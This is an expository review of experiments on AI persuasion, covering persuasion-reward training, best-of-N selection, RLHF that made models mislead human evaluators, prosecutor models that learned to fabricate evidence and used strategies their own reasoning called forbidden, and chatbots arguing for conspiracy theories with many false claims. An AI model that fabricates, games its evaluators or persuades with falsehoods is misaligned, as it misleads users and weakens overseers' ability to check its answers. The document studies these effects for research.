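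Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, show how cheap such an audience can be. A language model plays a listener with a hidden personality, for instance someone who resists any kind of pressure however good the argument. After each exchange, the program puts three yes-or-no questions to a temporary copy of the listener, such as whether it has become more open to the proposal. It reads off the probabilities of the two answers and discards the copy. If B is the average over the three questions of the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", the persuader's reward for that turn is

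(B after the turn − B before the turn) / 2

If "yes" rises from 30 to 50 per cent on all three questions and "no" falls from 60 to 40 per cent, B increases from −0.3 to 0.1 and the reward is 0.2.

Liu and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters using these turn-by-turn rewards and a reward for how the conversation ended. The listener fully accepted the trained model's proposals in 52.5 per cent of 120 scenarios. The rate was 35.8 per cent for the best version trained without the turn-by-turn rewards and 25.8 per cent for the best untrained model. The same reading of the listener, which needs no data from people, could also be used to rank candidate replies in a search.

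The listener follows rules that Liu and colleagues wrote. For example, if the persuader repeats a strategy more than twice without progress, the listener becomes permanently resistant to that strategy. The trained model also did well against other listener models, which suggests that it hadn't just learned the quirks of one model, but those listeners were also simulated. None of the three questions concerns whether the persuader's claims are true.

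### The cost to accuracy

To measure accuracy, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations. A version of the same model with access to web search then rated each claim from 0 to 100, and a claim counted as accurate if it scored above 50. On a sample of 198 messages, these ratings correlated at 0.84 with the average ratings of two professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 per cent of claims were accurate.

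Changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

| Comparison | Persuasive effect, points | Share of claims rated accurate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting from 12 replies, open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on persuasive conversations, open models | +0.3 (may be chance) | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 against GPT-4o of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

Selection itself lowered accuracy by only 2.2 percentage points, which means that about one claim in 45 changed from accurate to inaccurate. The scorer was given no information about accuracy that could have prevented this. The accuracy difference between the two versions of GPT-4o, which came from the developer's training and involved no search, was more than five times as large.

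Instructions also had a large effect on the number and accuracy of claims. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62 per cent were accurate. Under other instructions it made fewer than 10, of which 78 per cent were accurate. Although the fact-focused instructions asked for evidence and specific studies and did not request anything false, participants who talked to the model under them saw nine or ten false claims instead of about two.

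For the middle row of the table, the team trained the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This made the models more accurate but hardly more persuasive, perhaps because the team had removed the weakest models' conversations from the training set. So accuracy can change substantially without much effect on persuasion.

### Are the false claims doing the persuading?

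Persuasion and inaccuracy could rise together because false claims are themselves persuasive, or because whatever makes a model more persuasive also causes it to make more errors. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for evidence in two ways, and both results favour the second explanation.

The second experiment compared the larger Llama model when told to use fabricated information with the same model under the ordinary instructions to use facts and evidence. The model was 0.73 points less persuasive when told to fabricate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.74 points to a gain of 0.28, so the instruction to fabricate helped very little at best.

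But the instruction to lie barely changed the model's accuracy. The share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, from about 25 to about 27 per cent, so participants in both groups heard mostly true claims and many false ones. The result shows that telling this model to lie is a poor way to persuade, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen if most of its claims were false.

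The other evidence is statistical. Hackenburg and colleagues compared all the combinations of model, instructions and training in their data, and estimated how the average change in opinion depended on the number of claims and the number of inaccurate claims:

change in opinion = a + b × (all claims) + c × (inaccurate claims)

Each additional accurate claim is associated with a change of b, and each additional inaccurate claim with a change of b + c. The estimates of b and c imply the following.

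| Data | One more accurate claim, points | One more inaccurate claim, points |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, first conversation (13 models) | +1.21 | −2.24 |
| First experiment, second conversation (GPT-4o) | +0.43 | +0.23 |
| Second experiment | +0.49 | +0.14 |
| Third experiment | +0.31 | +0.01 |

Inaccurate claims were not associated with more persuasion than accurate ones in any row. In the first and last rows they were associated with significantly less, and in the other two the difference could be due to chance. The first row is the least informative because it includes some very weak models. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, was accurate 40 per cent of the time and moved opinion by about one point. Its false claims probably reflect general incompetence, and it would have persuaded few people even with true ones. The last row is more useful because it compares only leading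 models, and there the false claims contributed almost nothing to persuasion.

These are still comparisons between whole systems that differ in many ways, but they fit a simple account in which people respond to the amount of information, and a model made to supply more of it makes more mistakes. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the number of claims explains 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effects in their experiments, and 75 per cent among the commercial models.

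This account explains the gain from selection less well. With the open models, selected replies contained only 1.15 more claims per conversation than ordinary ones. Across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion, so the extra claims would account for 0.35 points. Using the estimate for the second experiment in the table above, they would account for about 0.56, but selection added 2.32. Unless the extra claims were unusually effective, most of the gain must come from something else that raised the replies' scores, perhaps how well they answered what the participant had just written.

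If false claims don't make text more persuasive, a developer could reject inaccurate candidates before choosing the most persuasive one and lose little persuasiveness. This is mildly reassuring about accidental falsehoods. It is less reassuring about deliberate deception, because the participants were forming opinions about policies and the errors were in the supporting details. A deceiver usually wants people to believe one particular false claim, and can surround it with true ones. Other experiments have directly tested whether people resist a false conclusion better than a true one.

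### When training replaces search

Falsehood increased much more when Wei, Desai and colleagues trained models to persuade instead of selecting among their replies (*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, 2026). They used records of trials from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small language model played the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence, and a larger one played a juror. After each of three rounds, the juror stated how likely it was to convict. Because the evidence was fixed, any factual claim that couldn't be traced to the list counted as fabricated.

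The prosecutor's reward was the juror's final belief minus its initial belief, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Over 100 rounds of updates, training made highly rewarded arguments more likely. Against a stubborn juror who began at 10 per cent, the untrained 8-billion-parameter prosecutor raised the probability of conviction by an average of 37 percentage points, and the trained one raised it by 86. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more when selling a house and giving nutrition advice, neither of which they had trained on.

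The juror in these games was a language model, and no people took part. Training moved the juror from serious doubt to near certainty, whereas even the most persuasive systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments moved people by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale. The same model also checked the arguments for fabrications, so the count could miss any that it is bad at detecting. The experiment shows what happens when a model learns to persuade an easily fooled audience. A human jury might have rejected some of the same fabrications.

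Wei and colleagues found that in these games, unlike in the experiments with people, false information was among the strategies most strongly associated with changes in belief. Their analysis covered 8,800 games and allowed for differences between cases, models and instructions. Misrepresenting the evidence and pressing the juror to update its belief also ranked high, but so did honest methods such as appeals to logic.

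The results may differ from those of the human experiments because the arguers had different amounts of true information available, rather than because falsehoods persuade models but not people. A model arguing about public policy can draw on a huge supply of true facts, whereas a prosecutor with a short list of evidence soon runs out and can then add information only by inventing it. If audiences respond to the amount of information, fabrication would make arguments more persuasive in the courtroom but not in the policy debate. Wei and colleagues did not separate the effect of the number of claims from the effect of their falsity, so this explanation remains possible.

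Some of the fabrication was probably not deliberate, because training had weakened the models' ability to tell the evidence from their own additions. Wei and colleagues showed each model claims it had fabricated and asked whether they were true. The models sometimes accepted the claims, and did so more often the longer they had trained. They also made more mistakes when the question came in the middle of the trial than on its own.

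Giving the prosecutor a list of acceptable and unacceptable strategies reduced misconduct at first, as did training it beforehand on examples of honest persuasion. Both benefits faded with further training for belief change alone. The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a strategy was forbidden, then immediately used it.

Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each kind of unacceptable strategy that appeared in a game. A stubborn juror's belief can rise by at most 0.9, so using three kinds cancels out the largest possible gain. Combined with the list of strategies, this penalty reduced the number of unacceptable strategies per game by 55 to 57 per cent. Adding honest examples written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, brought the reduction to 72 per cent for the smaller prosecutor and 60 per cent for the larger one.

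The penalty made the models less persuasive than they would have become without it. It also reduced coercion more than it reduced fabrication and other distortions. This may be partly because the penalty counts kinds of strategy rather than individual claims, so a prosecutor who has invented one piece of evidence can invent five more without increasing the penalty. A search could calculate this penalty for each candidate and subtract it from the candidate's score, but someone who wanted to deceive would have no reason to include it.

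Wei and colleagues also trained the prosecutors to recognise fabricated claims while they were learning to persuade. The models became almost perfect at recognising them, but used about as many unacceptable strategies per game as models without this training, since the reward for persuasion still depended on the juror's belief and not on how the prosecutors had changed it.

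## How often do people accept fluent wrong answers?

The jurors in the courtroom games were language models, so those games can't show how many convincing errors people would accept. Most people who ask a model a factual or technical question want the truth, and nobody is trying to deceive them. Several experiments have measured how often readers accept wrong answers in this ordinary situation.

### Training on approval

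*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to show clearly that a model can become more convincing without becoming more correct. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard way of training chatbots. Developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A search can use the same reward model to score answers.

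The team used two models of about 7 billion parameters, small at the time and badly outdated now. One answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs for difficult problems. For the reading questions, the team tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and a more general one trained on the preferences of visitors to the website Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The team chose this rule because people in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests before deciding whether a program worked.

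Thirty-five readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes per question to decide which option was right, with the passage in front of them. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Correct judgments earned more money, and nobody knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training. The false positive rates cover only problems that both versions got wrong, about 100 in each setting, so that the comparison is fair.

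| Task and reward | All answers misjudged, before → after training | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialized reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness hardly changed, but people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers. In the first row, readers did worse than a coin toss.

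Readers used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness does not explain the errors. Nine of the ten students and over 70 per cent of the readers made more errors with the trained models, which means the result was not caused by a few gullible people.

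Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the untrained version's evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model defended the wrong option with made-up economic statistics, and a reader commented that the "statement and statistics" showed that option was right. The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. Readers noticed that the untrained model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other.

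Before training, the model's faulty programs typically failed the first test that a student wrote. After training, they could pass all three to five of the student's tests. One such program passed only 27 per cent of the official tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58 per cent. The student accepted the trained model's program, whose tangled loops were too hard to follow, and rejected the untrained model's, whose clear structure made its mistake easy to see. So people can miss an error because an answer is hard to read, as well as because it is fluent.

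When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less. They also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method worked well on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on their own model.

### Was the training realistic?

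Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of this effect may come from faults in the training. They found that the code for the reading task cut the passages to under 500 tokens before the model received them. GPT-4o rated 86 to 88 per cent of the examples as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the options and the argument, but not the passage. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the models chose the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question.

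The researchers then fixed the setup that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced the language model with a newer one, and had it reason step by step before answering. Training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50. When they removed the passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from giving the models the passages.

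Each run occupied eight processors for about three days, and the team had the resources to repair only one of the three settings. They did not repeat the experiment with people. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, they write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the programming result.

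Wen and colleagues reply in the same post that popular training software often shortens texts, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate reviewers who don't have time to check long documents. The second point has some merit, because most people need about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage and their own readers had three. But it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that had to answer.

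The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, but it doesn't affect the measurements of people. Readers who had the passage in front of them accepted about two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers. The faults also make the experiment more relevant to search, where a scorer may likewise lack the evidence needed to judge an answer. Search with such a scorer would probably favour plausible arguments too, though less strongly than training does.

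The repaired model's higher accuracy also does not show how convincing its remaining errors are. It gives 28 wrong answers in every hundred, so if readers accepted 70 per cent of them, as they did in the original experiment, they would accept about 20. Before training, the model gave 51 wrong answers in every hundred, and readers would accept about 24 of them at the original rate of 47 per cent. Readers would therefore accept slightly fewer errors after training, even though each remaining error would be harder to spot.

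### What an explanation adds

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) took answers from a single model, DeepSeek R1, and varied what readers saw with them, whereas Wen and colleagues compared two versions of a model. The mathematics, physics and chemistry problems came from an entrance examination for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

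There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answer, and another also saw the reasoning trace, the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers. A third saw a summary of the trace. The other two saw explanations that a second model wrote afterwards, which argued that the answer was right for one group and gave reasons for and against it for the other.

| What readers saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
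|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, reasoning traces and one-sided explanations make people accept more answers "regardless of their correctness". The table does not show this for reasoning traces, which raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points but did not raise acceptance of wrong ones. The results for one-sided explanations fit the abstract better, but acceptance still rose more for right answers (14 points) than for wrong ones (4 points).

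Those 4 points could easily be chance. Each figure for wrong answers comes from about 100 judgments, so the difference between any two has a margin of error of roughly 14 points. The true margin is probably wider, because each person contributed four of the judgments. The two-sided explanation is the most promising format in the table. It lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7 points, and readers accepted more right answers than with no explanation, so they had not just become suspicious of everything. But 7 points is also within the margin of error, so the experiment is too small to establish that the format works.

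Two-sided explanations also have a weakness that a bigger experiment wouldn't remove. A model can write a case against any answer, so the reader still has to work out which objections apply. In one example the answer was right, and the case against it listed possible slips in the calculation, such as getting −1 instead of 1 or forgetting to halve a total, but didn't find one that DeepSeek R1 had made.

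Readers judged answers less accurately when they said the trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They accepted 87 per cent of those answers and judged 56 per cent correctly. When they said the trace hadn't helped, they accepted 36 per cent and judged 67 per cent correctly. These groups were not randomly assigned, and traces that readers found unhelpful may have come with wrong answers more often, as Palod and colleagues note.

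Knowing the subject helped more than any of the explanations. Among people who saw only the answer, those who said they knew the solution immediately judged 80 per cent of answers correctly. Those who said they couldn't solve the problem, who are the people most likely to ask a model for help, judged 47 per cent correctly.

Half of the answers were wrong by design, so the experiment shows how readers treat errors, not how many false answers they would believe in ordinary use. When readers saw the reasoning trace, 42 per cent of the answers they accepted were wrong. If only one answer in ten had been wrong and readers had judged the answers the same way, that share would have been about 7 per cent.

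### Length and confidence

The length of an explanation alone can also make people more confident in an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. The questions came from multiple-choice exams and trivia, and the models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all of which are now old.

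The team measured how often people rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59 or 60 per cent. The models' internal confidence, calculated from token probabilities, scored 75 to 78 per cent. The models therefore had information about their own reliability that their explanations did not convey.

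In a second experiment, the team varied the length of the explanations. Some gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words, while the longest typically ran to 64 to 115 words. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with the bare statement, a difference small enough to be chance. Since model judges also favour longer answers, a search that uses one may select for length, which makes people more confident without helping them judge whether an answer is right.

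The wording also had a strong effect. People trusted answers less when the explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". To see what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed the existing ratings, keeping only those in which the two happened to match. In this subset, people's confidence was closer to the models' true accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

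However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Across these experiments, people chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, whereas the model had been right on 39 per cent of those questions. People can learn that an answer is doubtful without knowing a better one, although outside an experiment the doubt might prompt them to look it up.

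Designers of a search system would need to choose its measure of confidence carefully. If the system used more confident wording when the winning score in a best-of-N selection was higher, its most overrated errors would sound the most certain.

### Which flaws do readers notice?

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues tested which flaws people notice in a model's reasoning. Each of 800 participants saw one image with a short text, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour in it was morally acceptable, and the reasoning behind the verdict. The team had edited some of the explanations to skip a necessary step, contradict themselves, or mention something in neither the image nor the text. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error.

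| Explanation | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Skipped a necessary step | 39.4% |
| Contradicted itself | 69.0% |
| Mentioned invented details | 66.3% |

Readers caught most of the contradictions and inventions but missed about 60 per cent of the omissions. These results may overstate how well people usually spot errors, because the question prompted readers to look for a mistake. Readers who missed an error agreed with the verdict and trusted the model almost as much as those who read a sound explanation.

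Omissions matter because they were the most common flaw Park and colleagues found in unedited explanations from six models. The competition solution that skipped all seven of its calculations had this kind of flaw. Models detected only 30 to 68 per cent of omissions, compared with 70 to 94 per cent of contradictions. A prompt that asked specifically about missing steps raised the detection rate to 90 per cent, but with it the models also flagged half of the sound explanations.

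A confident tone made readers less critical. Participants reported an error in 50 per cent of explanations with hedged wording, such as "might" or "perhaps", and in 41 per cent of those with confident wording, such as "definitely", counting sound and flawed explanations together. The difference was largest for omissions. Confident wording did not make people agree with the verdict more or report more trust in the model, so a developer who only surveyed users about their trust would have missed the effect.

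Moral verdicts differ from the factual answers in the other experiments because readers often have their own opinions about what is acceptable. Readers may also have thought some of the missing steps too obvious to state. The results are therefore better evidence of which flaws are hard to see than of how often people accept wrong factual answers.

### Decisions with and without explanations

Explanations that make people accept more right answers as well as more wrong ones may leave their decisions no better or worse. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 320 people that found no detectable difference in the quality of their decisions. Participants read a few facts about a person and predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount.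 All of them saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right in roughly 67 to 76 per cent of cases. A quarter saw only the prediction, and the rest also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

The team had recorded in advance that they expected more persuasive explanations to make decisions less accurate. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, but people followed the prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. An exploratory analysis, which needs a separate test, found that much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions.

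The extremely persuasive explanations did not produce the most agreement. Their exaggerated and manipulative language may have put readers off, and people also took longer to decide after reading them. In this task, a plain account of the reasons was enough to make people rely on the model more, so someone searching for the most emphatic version would have gained nothing. Unlike most chatbot users, the participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right.

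Explanations can also make language models less likely to flag unreliable answers. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used two models to judge forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. The team made some forecasts unreliable by replacing the record of earlier consumption with figures that were wrong for the season. The judges flagged 30 per cent of the unreliable forecasts without an explanation but only 15 per cent with one, because the explanations described the false figures as though they made sense.

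In another test, the judge models were about as confident after reading an explanation of a different week's forecast as after reading the correct explanation. No people took part, so these results are only indirect evidence about human readers. They are more direct evidence about search, where judge models also score candidate answers. A fluent explanation of a bad answer could raise that answer's score before any person sees it.

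## Are falsehoods as persuasive as truths?

Readers who accept half of a model's wrong answers may accept nearly all of its right ones, or hardly more than half. The effect of cheaper argument depends on which it is. Suppose that each honest message moves its reader t points towards the truth, and each deceptive message moves its reader f points away from it. With H honest messages and D deceptive ones, the total movement towards the truth is

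H × t − D × f

If writing becomes so easy that both sides send ten times as many messages, this total grows tenfold but keeps its sign. The total favors the truth when t/f is greater than D/H. If true and false claims are equally persuasive, t/f is 1 and the side that sends more messages wins. If true claims are twice as persuasive, deceivers need to send more than two messages for every honest one to win. This calculation is crude because the tenth message a person reads probably persuades them less than the first. But it shows why researchers look for a truth advantage, the extent to which true claims persuade people more than false ones under the same conditions.

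### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults that tested whether truths are more persuasive than falsehoods. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and the team kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. A model then argued for the theory with half of them and against it with the other half. Participants typically sent four or five messages over five to ten minutes and then rated their belief again. An automatic fact-check classed 91 per cent of the theories as false and 2 per cent as true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood.

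In the first experiment, 1,092 participants talked to a version of GPT-4o that had its usual safeguards removed and was allowed to invent evidence for either side. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The 1.5-point difference could easily be chance. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 1-point advantage for the truth to a 4-point advantage for the falsehood, so a large advantage for the truth is unlikely. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o and 814 new participants. Belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. The safeguards made little difference because the model still argued for the theory in 97 per cent of the conversations in which it was told to.

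In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it, a difference that the averages don't show. The model persuaded many people that a theory might have some merit, and persuaded a smaller number to abandon one almost entirely. Part of this gap may come from the scale, because participants started at 55 on average. Someone who starts above 60 can't rise by 40 points, but anyone who starts at 40 or higher can fall by that much.

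Results conflict on whether the model made a better impression when promoting the theory or arguing against it. In the first two experiments, participants thought its arguments were stronger and its manner less adversarial when it promoted the theory. A combined analysis of all four experiments found the opposite, and Costello and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

### Questions with a right answer

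Many conspiracy theories have decades of arguments behind them, which may make them easier to defend than an ordinary mistake. Quiz questions avoid this problem. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid 888 people for correct answers to a ten-question quiz. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader who was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of 354 other participants, who earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for.

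| Persuader | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who worked alone got 70.2 per cent right, so Claude was better than the paid persuaders at both helping and misleading. Whether the truth had an advantage depends on the measure. Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 percentage points when it argued for wrong answers, slightly more than the 12.2 points it added when it argued for right ones. But people working alone were right more often than wrong, so a truthful persuader had fewer answers to change. Claude cut the number of wrong answers by about 41 per cent when it argued for the truth, and the number of right answers by only about 22 per cent when it argued against it. The two effects almost match when measured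 in odds. The ratio of right to wrong answers was 2.4 without a persuader, and Claude roughly doubled it to 4.7 when arguing for the truth and halved it to 1.2 when arguing against it.

A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, was less favourable to the truth. From a baseline of 75.3 per cent, truthful persuasion raised accuracy to 83.6 per cent and deceptive persuasion lowered it to 57.8 per cent. The odds of a correct answer therefore rose by a factor of 1.7 with truthful persuasion and fell by a factor of 2.2 with deceptive persuasion.

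Quiz takers got better at resisting falsehoods during the quiz. Claude's success rate when arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, or 14 points over the whole quiz, while its success rate when arguing for right answers didn't fall significantly.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that any persuasive advantage truths have over falsehoods may depend on how much people already know. Psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics and probability, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5. In the first experiment, the fifth conversation was about a question on which the student had been very unsure, and the model always argued against the student's answer. Students switched answers 76 per cent of the time when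 the model was right and 82 per cent of the time when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second experiment also found no advantage for truths on these questions.

Each student's first conversation was about a question they had answered with high confidence, typically over 90 per cent. Across the two experiments, when the model disagreed, students switched answers 84 per cent of the time if it was right and 57 per cent if it was wrong. Students who were right probably knew something that counted against the model's case, which made them harder to persuade. The comparison was unplanned and rests on only about 110 conversations. If the difference holds up, it is still not very reassuring, because people mostly consult a model about things they don't already know.

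A third experiment with 420 students tested whether people can protect themselves by learning which advisers are unreliable. This time the last question was one the student had answered correctly with about 95 per cent confidence, and the model always argued for the wrong answer.

| Model's record on the first four questions | Switched to the wrong answer, students told the correct answer after each question | Switched to the wrong answer, students not told |
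|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who learned the correct answers became much warier of the model that had misled them. Students who did not get this feedback trusted it at least as much as the honest one. In other groups, the model stated its answer without arguing for it. This persuaded 17 per cent of students overall, compared with 42 per cent for conversations, so even students who were confident in a correct belief were vulnerable to argument.

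### Explanations of news headlines

*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) suggested that falsehoods might even be more persuasive than truths, though it used GPT-3, which is now long obsolete. In the main part of the study, 589 people rated headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then revise their ratings. Some saw only a true-or-false label, and others also saw an explanation. GPT-3 wrote five explanations for each side, and a program ranked them by their similarity to the headline and their lack of repetition, which made this a small best-of-N search with a very simple scorer.

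The coefficients in the paper's regression table imply these average ratings after feedback:

| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Honest label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Honest label and explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Deceptive label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Deceptive label and explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

The deceptive label caused most of the change in people's ratings. Adding an explanation raised ratings of false headlines by about another quarter of a point and lowered ratings of true ones by about the same amount, which was enough for people to rate false headlines slightly above true ones. Among another 610 people who judged trivia, explanations had no detectable effect beyond that of the label.

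Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, and concluded that the deceptive explanations were more persuasive. This is weak evidence that falsehoods have an advantage, because someone who already doubts a false headline can't lower their rating much when an honest system confirms the doubt, but can raise it a lot when a deceptive system contradicts it.

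The team also examined whether the logic of an explanation mattered. They called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the label was correct. One explanation supported a false headline about Anthony Fauci winning the Nobel Peace Prize by saying that he had received an honour for his research on HIV. That is invalid, because he could have received some other honour. The 2024 paper's text states that invalid explanations increased belief in false headlines, but its regression table shows a coefficient of −0.35, which means the opposite. The published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), corrected the sentence.

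Invalid explanations were less effective than valid ones, but they still worked. The coefficients imply that false headlines received an average rating of about 2.6 after a valid deceptive explanation, 2.35 after an invalid one, and less than 1.8 after honest feedback. The effect of logical validity is uncertain because the experiment included only eleven false headlines, four with valid deceptive explanations and seven with invalid ones. One of the valid explanations supported a story about Elon Musk offering to buy Facebook, and one of the invalid ones supported a story about the hanging of former vice-president Dick Cheney. Readers may have found the Cheney story harder to believe regardless of the logic.

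### Holding a model to the truth

People may not favour true claims by much, but a developer can build an advantage for them into the model. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued. It then raised belief by only 4.6 points when arguing for a conspiracy theory, about a third of the effect in the first experiment, but still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against one. These results make t/f about 2.4 in the sum at the start of this section, so someone promoting conspiracy theories would need about 2.4 conversations to offset each one against them.

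The team did not preregister this experiment, and its participants were on average about 11 years younger than those in the first two, so comparisons between experiments are less reliable than comparisons between groups within this one. The figures of 4.6 and 11.0 come from randomly assigned groups, and the gap between them is much larger than chance would plausibly produce.

The instruction reduced GPT-4o's persuasive effect in two ways. In about 15 per cent of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote the theory, it did not, and often argued against the theory while listing accurate facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model promoted the theory, but with only 64 per cent of its usual effect. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the first cause, but by their figures each accounts for roughly half.

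Belief in the theories still rose under the instruction, although only 6 per cent of the model's claims in favour of them were clearly false, compared with 23 per cent in the second experiment. A model can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context that would explain them. In the first two experiments, the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points, almost as much as the average conversation. This result fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that telling a model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive. It also suggests that the instruction did more than remove false claims, perhaps leading the model to include more context or to argue less one-sidedly.

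The fourth experiment compared four leading models of the time, all with their ordinary safeguards and with permission to invent evidence. This is what happened when the instructions were to promote the theory:

| Model | Change in belief, points | Conversations in which the model tried | Supporting claims rated false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
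| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most conversations and openly refused in another 16 per cent, so people who talked to it came away believing the theory less. When the other three models argued against the theory, they lowered belief by 17.1 points (Claude), 18.5 points (Grok) and 25.3 points (Gemini), and they raised it by about as much when they argued for it. Among these three, the model that made the fewest false claims was the most persuasive, which is further evidence that lies are not what makes a false case convincing.

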